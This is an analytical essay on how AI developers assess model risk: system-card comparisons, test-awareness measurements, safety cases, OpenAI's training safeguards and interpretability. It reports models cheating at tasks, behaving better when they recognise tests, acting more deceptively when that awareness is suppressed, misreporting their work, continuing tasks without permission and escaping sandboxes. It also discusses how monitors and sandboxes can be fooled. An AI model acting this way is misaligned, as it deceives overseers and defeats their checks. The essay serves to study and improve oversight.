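The judgement of a model's absolute risk depends heavily on earlier judgements. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose "very low" alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk from very low to low. Models had behaved badly during cybersecurity evaluations, and after disclosing these incidents the company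 was less certain than before.

Comparing a new model with one already assessed saves a great deal of work, and it is reasonable when the two are similar. But if the first assessment was too optimistic, every assessment that relies on it will be too. The practice has continued. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the update on alignment risk as a "delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment.

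Anthropic names METR among the external evaluators of Opus 5.5. METR used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties. Its findings agree with Anthropic's about research ability but give no independent support to the judgement about misalignment. METR drafted its summary under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text.

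Some of the card's results are hard to call good or bad. Without its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks and *dual-use* ones, which can serve both attackers and defenders, more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and it refused malicious requests least often. A company that defends hospital networks might welcome the change, while the police might not. They would still disagree even if Anthropic explained exactly what caused it.

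Small changes to a test can also change the result. The website All Things How republishes figures on how often earlier Claude models cheated at a set of tasks. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cheated 45 per cent of the time by default. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, Opus 4.6 cheated 37.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 cheated 12.5 per cent of the time. An auditor who ran only the default version would have concluded that the two models were equally honest.

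### Models that recognise tests

Test results are evidence of reliability only if a system behaves in use much as it did in tests. This is harder to assume of a language model than of a drug such as paracetamol, because the model may be able to detect that it is in a simulated scenario. If it behaves better when it detects this, its test record will overstate its reliability.

Some models say when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. These remarks are easy to count, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The natural language autoencoder revealed signs of such unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6, and unspoken reasoning in Mythos Preview about how a grader would score the work.

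Because nobody can look up what a model really believes to confirm these findings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurements changed as they should. The tool reported awareness of a test more often in actual tests than in ordinary conversations with users, and less often when the researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic. These results support the measurement in general, though any single report could still be wrong.

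Anthropic now reports how often such awareness seems to affect what a model does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and scores of 6 or more mean that it is connected to a specific choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more has risen with each model:

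| Model | Released | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 43% |

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that these figures don't show how awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave more carefully than usual, or it might take a risk because it assumes that nothing is at stake. For Mythos 5.2, cheema finds little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

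This omission is serious because the same percentage of recognised tests can mean very different things. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 36 per cent of 1,000 tests at random, the auditor will see about six failures and estimate a rate of 0.64 per cent, which is too low but not disastrously so.

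Now suppose the model misbehaves only in dangerous situations, where it does so 20 per cent of the time. The audit includes 100 such situations, and the model recognises 95 of them as tests because they are dramatic. The auditor will see about one failure instead of 20. If the model recognises none of the routine tests, it recognises fewer than 10 per cent of all the tests, yet the audit is almost useless. An auditor therefore needs to know *which* tests the model recognises and what it would have done if it had not recognised them.

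Researchers can estimate how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity that represents being tested and running the scenario again. All Things How reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, and that deceptive behaviour increased more than it had with earlier models. This suggests that some of the model's honesty in tests depended on recognising them. The result isn't conclusive, because suppressing part of a model's activity can also disturb other things. To check for this, Anthropic could compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated activity of similar strength.

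Ideally, a model would behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic encourages this in its published principles for Claude, where it allows the model to mention that it suspects a test but advises it to act as if the consequences may be real. Auditors would still need a reliable way to check that the model follows this advice, and a model might follow it only when it suspects it is being checked.

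### Arguing that a model is safe enough

A developer needs a way to combine all this evidence into a decision. Engineers in other dangerous industries use a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

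A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Suppose a company wants to release a model that writes software for customers. Its main claim might be that the risk of the model sabotaging their code is acceptable. It could support this with three smaller claims:

- the model attempts sabotage in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions, based on tests;
- an automated monitor catches 95 per cent of attempts, based on deliberately planted ones;
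- programmers who review the code catch 80 per cent of whatever the monitor misses.

Together these imply that sabotage succeeds in at most 1 session in 100,000. Writing out the argument helps critics see where it could be wrong. The tests may understate the first figure if the model recognised that it was being tested. The planted attempts may be easier to catch than real ones. If the sabotage that fools the monitor is also too subtle for the programmers to notice, their review adds nothing, and the upper bound rises to 1 session in 20,000.

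The critic can also accept every figure and still reject the conclusion. One success in 100,000 sessions might be tolerable for a model that designs websites, but not for one that maintains the software in pacemakers. A safety case is therefore a justification in the sense used here, with a stated standard and context. An explanation of how the model works can support one of the safety case's claims, but it isn't required if other evidence is strong enough.

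### OpenAI's rules for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed applying this idea before a model is finished. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

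Misbehaving agents had already caused several security incidents, including an attack in July on the AI company Hugging Face. The guidelines are partly a response to these. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of them:

- Developers should clean up training tasks and avoid rewarding models for cheating at them.
- They should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
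- They should use versions of the model from the current training run to look for ways out of the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which a model trains.
- They should monitor agents live, with a system that can pause a run automatically and alert a person on call.
- They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

The measures in this list examine what models do and write, so they would support inferences about a model's reasons mainly through its chain of thought. OpenAI therefore advises against giving this reasoning to the automated graders that reward a model, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well and to leave out anything suspicious. Following this advice helps keep the reasoning informative but can't make it complete, since models often omitted planted hints from their reasoning in the tests described earlier.

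The developer sets its own thresholds, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI addressed this gap on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By then it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to public use.

OpenAI says that at the research stage it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox. It also monitors frontier models in most of the settings where employees or customers use them, including every internal setting that involves tools. This argument for safety depends less on knowing a model's reasons, since a secure sandbox would contain a model whatever its objective.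 But OpenAI also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. As a model gets access to more of the world, the argument has to rest more on the model's alignment, which is the part developers find hardest to check.

An internal advisory group may review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both are part of the organisation whose product is under review. They may well be strict, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to test the argument behind a decision.

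An audit can lead a developer to cancel a release. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI could decide to cancel the release from the model's behaviour alone. Failing a test is good evidence of a fault even if the model might have recognised the test, because recognising it would more often hide a fault than create one. Approving a model is harder, since a pass might only mean that a fault stayed hidden.

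Mowshowitz doubts whether OpenAI's proposals would be enough, but thinks they would be far better than current practice if the company fully implemented them.

### How much can inspection add?

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review of mechanistic interpretability for safety, argues that testing a model's behaviour and training it to behave well are not robust against *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well because doing so serves some other objective. Two models could give identical answers in every test even if only one was deceptive. An auditor who could read their internal activity might be able to tell them apart.

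According to the review, it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for detecting the failures that behavioural tests miss. The risks it lists include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, methods that fail once a model is in use, and effort diverted from other safety work. It concludes that interpretability is one methodology among many. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network, had argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably detect deception and should be one layer of several.

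Researchers also disagree about what to aim for. The review contrasts an *ambitious* programme, which seeks a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, with a *pragmatic* one, which judges methods by whether they help with specific safety tasks. The addition network is the best evidence for the ambitious programme, but even there the proven guarantees were much weaker than the network's actual performance. Anthropic's investigation of the Russian replies is closer to the pragmatic programme, because it found the malformed data without requiring a complete understanding of Claude Opus 4.6.

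Much of the dispute depends on whether the auditor is trying to find a fault or to show that there isn't one. A tool that makes many mistakes can still help her find a fault if it gives her a good lead that she can confirm in some other way. To rule a fault out, she needs to know that the tool would have detected it. She can't know this from a description that loses a fifth or more of the variation in a model's activity, because the deception might be in the part it leaves out. Anthropic described its interpretability methods for Opus 4.6 as practical tools with which it had "experimented", which suits finding faults better than ruling them out.

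Inspection can already show when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it, which behavioural tests can't easily do. The 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 is a specific reason to discount the model's good scores, though it doesn't establish that the model is deceptive.

The usefulness of inspection tools in an audit depends on keeping them out of training. If a developer rewarded a model whenever a natural language autoencoder found no sign of deception in its activity, the model might become honest, or it might learn to represent deception in a form the tool doesn't detect. The tool would give the same clean report in both cases. OpenAI already hides the chain of thought from graders for this reason. A developer could similarly reserve some inspection tools for the final audit, but retraining a failed model until it passes would gradually make those tools part of its training too.
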